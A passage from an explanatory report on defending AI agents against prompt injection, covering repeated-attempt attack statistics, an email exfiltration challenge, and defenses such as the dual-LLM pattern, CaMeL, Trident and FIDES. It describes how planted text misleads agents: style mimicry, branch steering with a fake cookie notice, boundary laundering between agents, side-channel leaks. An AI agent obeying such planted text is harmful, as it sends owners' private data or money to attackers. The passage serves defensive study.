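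Most successful attacks on the models trained to ignore injections imitated the style of the developers' instructions. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer a passage's source partly from its style. Sandwiching fails for a different reason. It draws the model's attention back to the owner's request, but planted text can present the attacker's task as a step that the request requires.

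Detectors failed because many of the successful attacks looked like routine office rules. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of legitimate mail. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem, although Nasr and colleagues still recommend them as a low-effort way to block unsophisticated attacks.

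People were better attackers than software. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants together broke every scenario. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because hundreds of them tried and only one needed to succeed. But an assistant used by millions of people also faces many attackers at once.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defenses could be broken, not how much effort it took. Their attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see the confidence score after each try. A stranger who sends an email usually gets no feedback, but can download an open-source detector or open an account with the same assistant and practice there, as Zenity's researchers did with Comet. The results also come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71 percent does not show that it is the best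 of the twelve. Researchers have barely begun to test defenses that sit outside the model in this way.

### Training against attacks that keep changing

StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers all trained a model on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of manipulated pictures also failed. Generating new attacks throughout training, each aimed at the current version of the model, did give some protection there.

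Google DeepMind (2025) describes "model hardening", in which an automated attacker generates injections aimed at sensitive information, and the developers fine-tune Gemini to ignore them and complete the user's request. SecurityWeek reports that this reduced the success rate of one adaptive attack in an email scenario from 99.8 percent against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6 percent against Gemini 2.5.

The attack still worked more than half the time on a model that Google DeepMind had trained specifically to resist such attacks. Google DeepMind did not claim that training would stop every adaptive attack, and Google added other safeguards around the model, such as classifiers and requests for the user's confirmation. The training does make attacks harder, but how much that helps depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

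### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, show how repeated attempts affect the attack success rate. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, attacked the model in coding environments with an adaptive tool called Shade. The success rate is the share of cases in which at least one of the allowed attempts worked.

If attempts were independent and each had the same probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.047, ten attempts would give 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38 percent.

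| Attempts | Measured success rate | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured rates are lower than they would be if the attempts were independent, so a case that has survived several attacks must be more likely than average to survive the next. The most natural explanation is that some cases are easier to break than others. Suppose half of them had a 9.4 percent chance of being broken by each attempt and the other half could not be broken. The average success rate for a single attempt would still be 4.7 percent, but even a thousand attempts could not break more than half the cases.

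The figures fit this explanation. From the second attempt to the tenth, each attempt succeeded in about 3.9 percent of the cases where all earlier ones had failed. From the eleventh to the hundredth, the rate was about 0.65 percent. The attacker would have broken the easy cases early, leaving mostly hard ones for the later attempts. The tool may also have stopped producing new kinds of attack, which would lead to the same pattern.

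Correlation between attempts helps the defender only modestly. A company that tested each case once would measure an attack success rate under 5 percent, but an attacker with a hundred tries at each case would succeed in almost two-thirds of them.

An attacker can easily send a hundred emails, each worded differently. A human assistant who received dozens of peculiar requests in one morning would become wary, but an agent that handles every email in a fresh context has no memory of the previous ones. The attacker can also send one email to each of many people. The expected number of successes is then the number of emails multiplied by the average success rate, even if the attempts are correlated.

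Correlation between outcomes can even help an attacker who tests an email before sending it. If the outcome depends mostly on the text and the set-up, an email that works on the attacker's own account will probably work on other people's. For example, the final version of ShadowLeak succeeded in all of Radware's repeated tests.

These figures come from coding tasks and a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Shade could also adapt its attacks, which is harder for an attacker who gets no reply. The figures are better evidence that risk grows with repeated attempts than of how likely a particular inbox is to be compromised today.

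### Six thousand emails and no leak

The best public evidence that a model can resist planted instructions is a challenge that Irarrázaval described in June 2026, in which more than 6,000 emails failed to get a secret file out of an OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. Contestants impersonated administrators, invented security emergencies and wrote in several languages, and one person sent 20 variations in four minutes.

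The prompt's only defense was four short rules, which forbade the agent to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data out on the basis of an email. Irarrázaval saw the model repeatedly refer to these rules in its reasoning. Similar instructions worked much less well in Varonis's tests with other models, where an OpenClaw agent broke an explicit rule to verify senders.

The rules also made the test easier for the agent than ordinary office work. They named the secret file, so the model didn't have to work out what was confidential. A real mailbox holds thousands of documents that are fine to send to some people and not to others, and nobody has written a rule for each. The agent was able to send replies, but its owner had told it not to, because answering everyone would have been too expensive. A contestant therefore had to get it to break two instructions at once,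 the one against replying and the one against revealing the file.

Irarrázaval didn't measure utility either, so an agent that treated every email as hostile and never answered would have scored just as well. Early in the experiment, crude attacks put the agent on guard against the other emails in the same batch. This spoiled that part of the experiment, but it also suggests a possible defense. An assistant that could see a burst of strange messages together might be harder to fool than one that sees them one at a time.

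The volume of email did some damage even though nothing leaked. Processing it cost more than $500, or roughly eight cents an email, though sponsors helped cover the bill. Google's fraud detection also suspended the agent's Gmail account, which took three days to restore. Repeated attempts are therefore more likely to be noticed than their low price suggests, but an attacker could avoid this attention by spreading the emails over weeks or across many victims.

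Irarrázaval's challenge tested one model, one secret and one set of rules. Afterward, Irarrázaval was less worried about prompt injection but still wouldn't give an agent arbitrary permissions. A repeat would include weaker models and have the agent answer every email, because Irarrázaval considers an exchange of 20 messages more dangerous than 20 separate attempts.

In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6, the success of attacks depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

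A personal agent may do both kinds of work in one afternoon. The zeros in coding and in the email challenge are real results, but an owner can't infer from either what will happen when the agent opens a browser.

### Newer models

Several results from 2026 suggest that resistance to planted instructions has improved since Opus 4.6. Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, run with the UK AI Security Institute, covers 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that single attack attempts succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 18 percent against Opus 4.6, and that the rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero at 100 attempts. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

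For coding, Digital Applied (2026) cites a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, down from 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, and the rate could refer to scenarios or to individual attempts. If attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 0.41 percent of scenarios, the defense is very strong. If 0.41 percent of individual attempts succeeded, and they were independent, at least one attack would succeed within 200 attempts in about 56 percent of scenarios.

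These numbers also don't form a single trend, because developers keep changing their tests. Anthropic, for example, used a new benchmark for part of its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 4.6 scored zero in coding in February, and the later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09 percent, but tougher attacks are a more likely reason than a weaker model. Comparing models in the same test is more reliable than comparing one year's report with the next. Fable 5 is no longer current, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates Fable 5's latest successor to November 9.

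OpenAI's results across two models show better resistance to attacks typed by the user (direct injection) than to attacks that arrive from outside (indirect injection). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones when attacks came through tools and external content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for a newer model, which resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones.

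The second score means that about one indirect attack in 35 got through, nearly 300 times the rate for direct attacks, even though both scores look close to perfect. The score for indirect attacks is the relevant one for someone whose assistant reads mail from strangers.

The security company PromptArmor tests models on long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, using attacks modelled on ones it has seen in practice. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though the company has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses. If the claim is right, the model withstood every other known benchmark, which reflects well on Google, but the successful attacks are further evidence that good results on existing tests are a weak guide to how a model will do on a new one.

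OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and nothing in the evidence so far suggests that this is too pessimistic. Nasr and colleagues note that experiments can't prove a defense sound, since the best possible result is that determined attackers tried and failed. Narisetty and colleagues point out that training reduces the number of incidents but doesn't limit the damage each one can do. At the 0.1 percent rate measured for Mythos Preview, an attacker who emailed 100,000 assistants could still expect about 100 to obey, each with whatever permissions its owner had granted.

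## How does keeping untrusted text away from the planning model work?

Training makes a model less likely to obey planted text, but the same model still reads a stranger's email and decides what to do next. Structural defenses, which ordinary software enforces outside the model, are built on the assumption that some planted text will always mislead a model. One group uses capability separation, which denies powerful tools to the component that reads untrusted content. An attacker may still mislead that component, but the component can't send, delete or buy anything.

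### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant into two language models and an ordinary software program called the controller. The planning model, which Willison calls the privileged LLM, receives the owner's request, plans the steps and can call tools, but never receives text that a stranger might have written. The quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. The controller runs the tools and stores each result as a named variable, which the planning model can refer to by name without receiving its contents.

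When the owner asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together as follows:

1. The controller passes the owner's request to the planning model.
2. The planning model asks for the latest email and names the result $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
4. The planning model asks for the quarantined model to summarize $VAR1.
5. The controller inserts the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the summary as $VAR2, and tells the planning model only that the summary is ready.
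6. The planning model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the summary appears on the owner's screen.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it can only write text. The controller also has to keep the variables' contents out of the planning model's prompt for the rest of the conversation. In the calendar attacks on Gemini, planted text stayed in the conversation and took effect after the owner's next message.

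Willison lets the quarantined model send an answer directly to the planning model only when the controller can verify the answer's form, for example by checking that it is one category from a fixed list. A one-word label is too short to contain an instruction, although planted text can still make the quarantined model choose the wrong label.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated and less pleasant to use, and any later feature that mistakenly lets untrusted text reach the planning model removes the protection. A summary could also still persuade the owner to copy private data into a website, and the owner could paste a stranger's text into a request. The phishing email that Barracuda described in October 2026, with hidden text meant to produce a misleading summary, could work just as well against this design.

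### What planted text can still change

The dual-LLM pattern protects a program's control flow (which actions it takes and in what order) but not its data flow (the values that pass through those actions).

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, shows how planted text can still cause harm when the planning model never reads it. In the paper's example, an owner asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model can work out the steps without seeing the notes, but the quarantined model has to read them to find the address. If someone has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planning model sees only the name of the variable that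 holds the address, so it follows the steps the owner wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models this gap mathematically. In its model of a dual-LLM agent, an injection can only corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but the attacker can make that answer depend on anything in the query, including secrets. A quarantined model that receives a stranger's email with the owner's private files could therefore hide some of the private data in an ordinary-looking reply. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping private data out of queries that contain untrusted text.

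### How CaMeL checks the values

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduced CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") to close the gap. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that the flaw was new to him and called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

CaMeL keeps the two models but has the planning model write its whole plan as a computer program before the system reads any outside content. The program uses a restricted version of Python, a language that models already write well. A simplified plan for Bob's document might look like this:

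```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes, Text)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The last item in each request to the quarantined model specifies the form of the answer. If that form is an email address, the system would reject a paragraph of instructions but accept the attacker's address.

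An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program and calls the tools. CaMeL's designers built their own interpreter so it could track which values each new value came from, and it attaches capability tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag. Sources record where a value came from, and Readers record who may receive it. The address in Bob's case comes from the notes, so its tags show that origin even though the quarantined model produced it.

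Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function written for that tool. The policy receives the tool's name, the values the program is about to pass to it, and their tags. It returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. The table shows roughly how this would work for Bob's document.

| Step | Which model reads the content | What the tags record |
|---|---|---|
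| Find the notes | Neither | The notes are the source |
| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | The name came from the notes |
| Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model | The address came from the notes |
| Fetch the document | Neither | The document came from the owner's files, and certain people may read it |
| Send the email | Neither | The policy compares the recipient with the document's permitted readers |

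Suppose planted text has changed the address. The first four steps run normally. At the last step, the policy detects that the recipient's address came from the notes and is not among the document's permitted readers. The interpreter then blocks the email or asks the owner to approve it. Clever wording in the planted text can't change this result, because the policy checks only the tags and the address.

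The tags can't show whether the address is correct, since Bob's real address comes from the same notes as a false one would. If Bob already has access to the document, the email goes out. Otherwise, the owner has to approve it even when there is no attack, and must notice if the address is wrong. Planted text could also change the document's name, and CaMeL might then send Bob a different file that he is allowed to read. CaMeL can therefore enforce its policies on who receives data, but it can't guarantee that the assistant does the task correctly.

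CaMeL's tags are called "capabilities", as is Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, but they are records used by a policy and don't grant access to anything. Both mechanisms prevent a program from using all of its authority for every request.

Separating the models may also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the owner's computer. The company hosting the planning model would then see the owner's requests but none of the owner's mail.

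### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks. CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's score as 67 percent, which appears to come from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

The result depends heavily on the model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with its own measurements of the undefended model.

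| GPT-4o on AgentDojo | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

With GPT-4o and no attack, CaMeL completed about 29 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended model. Attacks cut the undefended model's score by 33 points but had almost no effect on CaMeL's, because planted text could not divert its plan. Someone whose mailbox is rarely attacked would mostly notice that CaMeL completes fewer tasks.

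CaMeL's designers report that in the median task it also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) retested CaMeL and again found no successful attacks, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

### Policies that someone has to write

The CaMeL paper states that the design does not fully solve prompt injection. One problem is that someone has to write the security policies and keep them up to date. For a personal assistant, this could mean deciding which contacts may receive which files. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any design that requires ordinary users to think about such policies.

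A company with hundreds of connected services would need hundreds of policy functions, and Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest sorting actions by risk. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file within the owner's account might need a quick confirmation, and sending email or money would need the full check and stronger approval. They work for a security company and did not test this scheme on CaMeL.

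A strict policy can also make the assistant less useful, because it blocks legitimate actions or asks the owner about them, and owners who receive too many questions may start approving everything. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

### Leaks through side channels

A side channel reveals information through a program's behavior instead of through the data it sends. Suppose a plan fetches a web page once for every unread message in a mailbox. The requests contain no private data, but the site's operator can count them and learn how many unread messages there are. Tallam and Miller describe two similar channels, in which a program stops with an error only when a secret meets some condition, or takes longer to run for some secrets than for others. CaMeL has a strict mode that can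 restrict actions inside a loop or condition that depends on private data.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap in CaMeL's tracking. The interpreter marks a variable as secret when a program changes it because of a secret, but not when the program leaves it unchanged for the same reason. The unchanged variable still looks public, although its value now reveals something about the secret, and a later step can use it to decide whether to send an email.

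They found another leak outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocks a plan can depend on a secret, and the surrounding software may try again after a block. Each result reveals one bit, but the software doesn't limit retries, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

These leaks are harder to exploit than a false address, because an attacker who controls only an email can't write CaMeL's program and needs the planning model to produce one with the right structure. But they show that CaMeL's tracking is incomplete, and there is no mathematical proof that it catches every flow of data. CaMeL's designers call formal verification a "crucial direction" for future work. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents with a machine-checked proof of this kind, although the proof also doesn't cover what an observer might learn from a program that never finishes.

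### Six ways to restrict an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) places the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL within a wider set of six design patterns. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Example in a personal assistant |
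|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may not see the results of its actions | The owner asks for tomorrow's meetings, the model picks a command from a fixed menu, and ordinary software displays the calendar |
| Plan-then-execute | Outside text may not change the list of planned actions | For a request to send today's schedule to the owner's boss, the plan allows one calendar search and one email to that address |
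| Map-reduce | A model that reads a document may not use tools or return free text to a model that can | Separate models check whether each file is an invoice and answer only yes or no, and the assistant emails the matches to an accountant |
| Dual LLM | The planning model may not read untrusted text | A quarantined model finds an address in an email, and the planning model uses it only by its variable name |
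| Code-then-execute | Outside text may not change the program the model has written | The program reads the calendar, has another model format it, and emails the result to the boss |
| Context minimization | The owner's request may not remain in the prompt after it has served its purpose | The owner's request includes text copied from a website, and the software turns it into a calendar search, then removes the request before the model writes an answer |

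The patterns give different amounts of protection. An action selector resists anything planted in the calendar because the model never reads the calendar. If a plan-then-execute agent is asked to send the owner's schedule to their boss, planted text can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the whole message. Context minimization addresses text that the owner pastes in, which the other patterns generally treat as trustworthy.

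A fixed plan can also include tools that look harmless but are dangerous in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that is only allowed to search for files and move them. Planted text could make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The map-reduce pattern limits this risk, because a malicious file can affect only the yes-or-no answer about itself.

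An email and calendar assistant could use plan-then-execute, code-then-execute or dual LLM, but all three leave some risk in what the assistant writes. For example, if the owner replies to an attacker's email, planted text could cause the assistant to include private information in the reply as invisible characters. The owner might not notice this even when asked to review the message.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Their patterns work by making an agent less general, so a developer has to know in advance which tasks it should handle.

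### When the email determines the plan

An assistant can't fix its plan in advance if it has to read an email to find out what to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect such tasks to be rare for an email and calendar assistant. In one of their examples, a user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information its sender wants. The assistant can plan to read the email, search for the information and send a reply before it knows what the search terms will be.

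*Trident* (2026), a proposal for a more flexible design, sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. A request to tell Jane that the owner will be 15 minutes late specifies the whole action. A request to finish the tasks in Jane's email about the weekend's buffet specifies the sender and subject but not the actions. The request "Do what Jane's email says" specifies almost nothing, and no policy can then always distinguish the owner's intentions from an attacker's.

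Few requests in existing tests require an agent to revise its plan as it works. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to plan again after reading something. The rest suit a design that plans first, as CaMeL does, so CaMeL's score on AgentDojo may overstate how useful it would be to someone with more open-ended requests.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require replanning. The tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each includes a helpful instruction from outside, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. CaMeL lost much of its utility on these tasks because it followed its original plan too rigidly. The benchmark's attacks were generic, so the results are better evidence of lost utility than of how well the defenses would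 resist a determined attacker.

Owners who want summaries, reminders and messages to known people would lose little from a fixed plan, but CaMeL can't plan a task like "handle my inbox."

### Letting limited answers through

*Trident* lets a limited amount of information from untrusted content reach the planning model. It uses three language models. The planner chooses actions without reading untrusted text, the data model reads that text but has no permissions, and the policy model writes the security rules using only trusted inputs. Ordinary software called the reference monitor checks everything the three models produce.

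The planner can send the data model queries that have a fixed set of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, which the monitor deducts from a budget, β. Failed queries and blocked actions also give the planner information, so the monitor deducts them from a second budget, σ. The planner sees only a name in place of any other text, as in Willison's design.

With the trusted inputs and random choices fixed, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) observable sequences of actions. Three yes-or-no answers and no feedback allow at most 2³, or eight, sequences. When β and σ are both zero, planted text can't change the sequence. The developers proved this bound and had a computer check the proof. Even a small set of sequences can include unsafe ones, so Trident also needs policies that limit what the planner can do.

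In Trident's main example, Jane forwards a caterer's email about a company event, and her employee asks the assistant to do what the email requests and pay from the team's account. The planner can receive the fact that the email contains an invoice, but not the email's wording. The employer's rules allow payments of up to $5,000 to vendors already on file. Once the planner determines that a payment is needed, the monitor takes the account number from the vendor's trusted record, so a line in the email announcing new bank details has no effect. No trusted record contains the correct amount, so planted text could still inflate the bill, but only up to the $5,000 limit.

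The developers tested Trident on 45 tasks of their own that require reading untrusted data. Under attack, it completed 54 to 74 percent of them, depending on the model, and on average did better than the other defenses tested, including CaMeL. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the actions that needed approval. The proof covers the monitor regardless of how the language models behave, but it assumes that the employer's rules and vendor records are correct.

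*Twin Agent* (2026) is a simpler compromise. One agent explores the untrusted content and sends short hints to another that can act. Changing how much the hints may contain trades security against utility. In its developers' tests, Twin Agent kept much of the original agent's utility, but it has no formal guarantee, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack might defeat it.

### Catching a bad plan before it runs

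CaMeL checks policies while the plan runs, so it may not find a problem until the last step, after many model calls. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check before the first step. Their system, CaMeLoT, maps every path the plan could take and tests that map against rules covering the whole run.

For example, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. If some path through the plan disconnects the computer without approval, CaMeLoT rejects the plan and shows the planning model that path so it can write a better one. The check uses no model or tool calls. It can't test facts the system learns only later, such as an actual email address, so CaMeL's own checks still run. It also simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

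Tallam and Miller suggest reusing plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary software where the data has a predictable format. They say this cut token use and delays by up to half in internal tests, but they give few details. A personal assistant receives many similar requests, so reusing plans seems a sensible way to save tokens and time.

### Agents that operate a screen

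An agent that works through a graphical interface normally looks at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such an agent can plan without looking. The planning model writes one large program with branches for what might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. While the program runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen, finds buttons and answers yes-or-no questions. The answers determine which branch the program takes.

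These plans are much longer than those for tools with clear names and functions. They averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run didn't use.

The researchers report keeping up to 57 percent of a leading model's original performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defense, and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the defended agent solved 31 of them, or 28 percent. Allowing five attempts makes sense for tasks the agent can safely repeat and check, but not for a task like a bank transfer.

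The defense increased token use by a factor of 1.88. The researchers also adapted FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the planning model chooses one action at a time. This version increased token use by a factor of 29.6 because the planning model had to process the history again at every step.

A fixed plan prevents planted text from adding an action the planning model did not write, but attackers can still influence which branch of the plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many plans include a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the researchers made an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The quarantined model returned the advertisement's position, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's code caught only some versions of the attack.

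CaMeL's policies are less useful here than for email. A command to send an email has a clear meaning and a recipient that a policy can check, but a click at a certain position could dismiss a notice, delete a file or approve a payment, depending on what is there.

### Several agents, each protected separately

Many assistants divide work among specialized agents, and protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't necessarily protect the whole system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a central agent asked one agent to search a database and another to send messages. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to someone else.

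The database agent and the central agent both treated the instruction as untrusted data. The central agent then included the summary in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as though its user had written it, and added an email to the attacker to its plan. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because the text loses its untrusted status when it passes from one agent to another. Gemini's separate agents failed in a similar way in the calendar attacks.

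Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for untrusted values, with the tags attached. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with each agent protected separately, and 0.0 percent with the new channels. The Slack example shows that an attack aimed at the boundary can work when agents are protected separately, despite the low success rate in the tests. The new channels reduced utility, though only modestly for the strongest models.

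### What Chrome adopted

Google has used part of this approach in a consumer product. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that reviews each action the browser's agent wants to take. The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic, and Google Cloud lists it among the protections for Chrome's auto browse feature.

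Unlike CaMeL, Chrome lets its planning model read web pages, which Parker acknowledges makes the model "inherently vulnerable" to planted text. Chrome instead isolates the critic, which receives only a description of the proposed action and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model tries again, and after repeated failures the user can take over.

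This arrangement lets the agent change its plan when a page contains something unexpected, so it can do tasks that CaMeL can't. But it gives up CaMeL's guarantee that outside text can't add an action to the plan. The critic is also a language model, and it judges actions proposed by a planning model that the page may have misled. An attack could therefore succeed if the proposed action looks reasonable without the page's context.

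Chrome also has fixed rules that don't depend on the critic's judgment. One restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, which makes it harder to hide private data in an address, as the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT did. Parker says Google continuously tests the system with automated attacks but doesn't publish the success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the critic adds.

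## How does taint tracking decide which actions are still safe?

In taint tracking, software outside the model puts a taint label on data from an untrusted source, copies the label to anything the agent produces from that data, and checks the labels before each high-privilege action. The agent can choose each step as it works, whereas CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads any outside content and so can't handle tasks whose steps depend on what an email says. CaMeL's capability tags work similarly to taint labels, but they follow the variables of a program written in advance.

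Taint tracking comes from information-flow control, a field that goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Denning's model gives every piece of data a security class and lets information move only to a class that is at least as restrictive. The classes form a lattice, which means any two have a single least restrictive class that is at least as strict as both, so software can always work out a label for combined data. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* follows this idea through to recent defenses for agents, which aim to keep untrusted data from influencing tool calls, memory and other lasting changes without permission.

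### Two labels and how they combine

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give data two labels. The integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and in its simplest form is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When an agent combines inputs, the result is untrusted if any input was, and only people who may read every input may read the result.

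If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then the permitted readers of something made from x and y are:

R(result) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Suppose Alice and Bob may read the notes of a meeting, and Alice and Carol may read a budget file. Since {Alice, Bob} ∩ {Alice, Carol} = {Alice}, the agent may send a summary of both documents only to Alice. If the summary also uses a file that only Bob and Carol may read, the intersection is empty and the summary can go only to the agent's owner.

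### How one email blocks a payment

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for sinks. An agent may take a consequential action, such as moving money, only if every input is trusted, including the context in which the model chose the action. It may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

The table shows the integrity policy at work when an owner asks an agent to pay the rent and then check the mail.

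| Step | Integrity of the agent's context | Could the agent now transfer money? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner makes the request | Trusted | Yes |
| The agent reads the bank's own record of the balance | Trusted | Yes |
| The agent opens an email from outside | Untrusted | No |
| The agent summarizes the email | Untrusted | No |

A harmless newsletter has the same effect as an email containing an attack, because the label means only that a stranger could have influenced what the model does next. The label lasts as long as the email stays in the prompt, so it would cover the attacks on Gemini in which planted text took effect only when the owner sent another message.

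With only the confidentiality policy, planted text could still make the agent send a document, but only to people already allowed to read it. The integrity policy alone would stop planted text from triggering the email, but the model could still send a private file to the wrong person by mistake.

### How FIDES keeps the context trusted

An agent that loses the ability to act whenever it opens an email is not much of an assistant. FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, avoids this by keeping most untrusted text out of the planning model's context. If an owner asks for a summary of the three latest emails and wants it sent to a colleague on Slack, FIDES works as follows:

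1. The planning model calls the mail tool, and the results arrive with a label on each field. A timestamp from the mail system can be trusted even if the body of the email is not.
2. FIDES compares each label with the label on the context. It stores any field that would make the context less trusted in a variable, and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a quarantined model to summarize the stored emails. The summary goes into another variable, with an untrusted label.
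4. The planning model calls the Slack tool, giving the colleague's name and the variable that holds the summary.
5. FIDES puts the summary back into the call and checks the policy. The model chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context, and the policy allows the text of a message to be untrusted, so the call goes ahead.

FIDES and Willison's dual-LLM pattern both use variables to hide content from the planning model. The dual-LLM pattern hides everything a stranger might have written, while FIDES hides only what would change the label. The planning model in FIDES can still choose a new step after each result.

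Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from an email. Suppose the owner wants a calendar event if one of the emails asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and show that answer to the planning model. The label records the answer's type as well as its origin, and types are ranked by how much information they carry, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a list to free text. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted yes or no, which gives an attacker one bit of influence, and reject an untrusted paragraph. The quarantined model next extracts the date and participants into a variable for the calendar tool. An attacker could still make the agent add a false meeting, but could not make it do something else.

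### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic planner that puts every result straight into the context. They ran each with and without policy checks, using GPT-4o and one of AgentDojo's static attacks. The task figures in the table are simple averages over AgentDojo's four environments.

| Planner | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks | Successful attacks, no checks | Successful attacks, with checks |
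|---|---|---|---|---|
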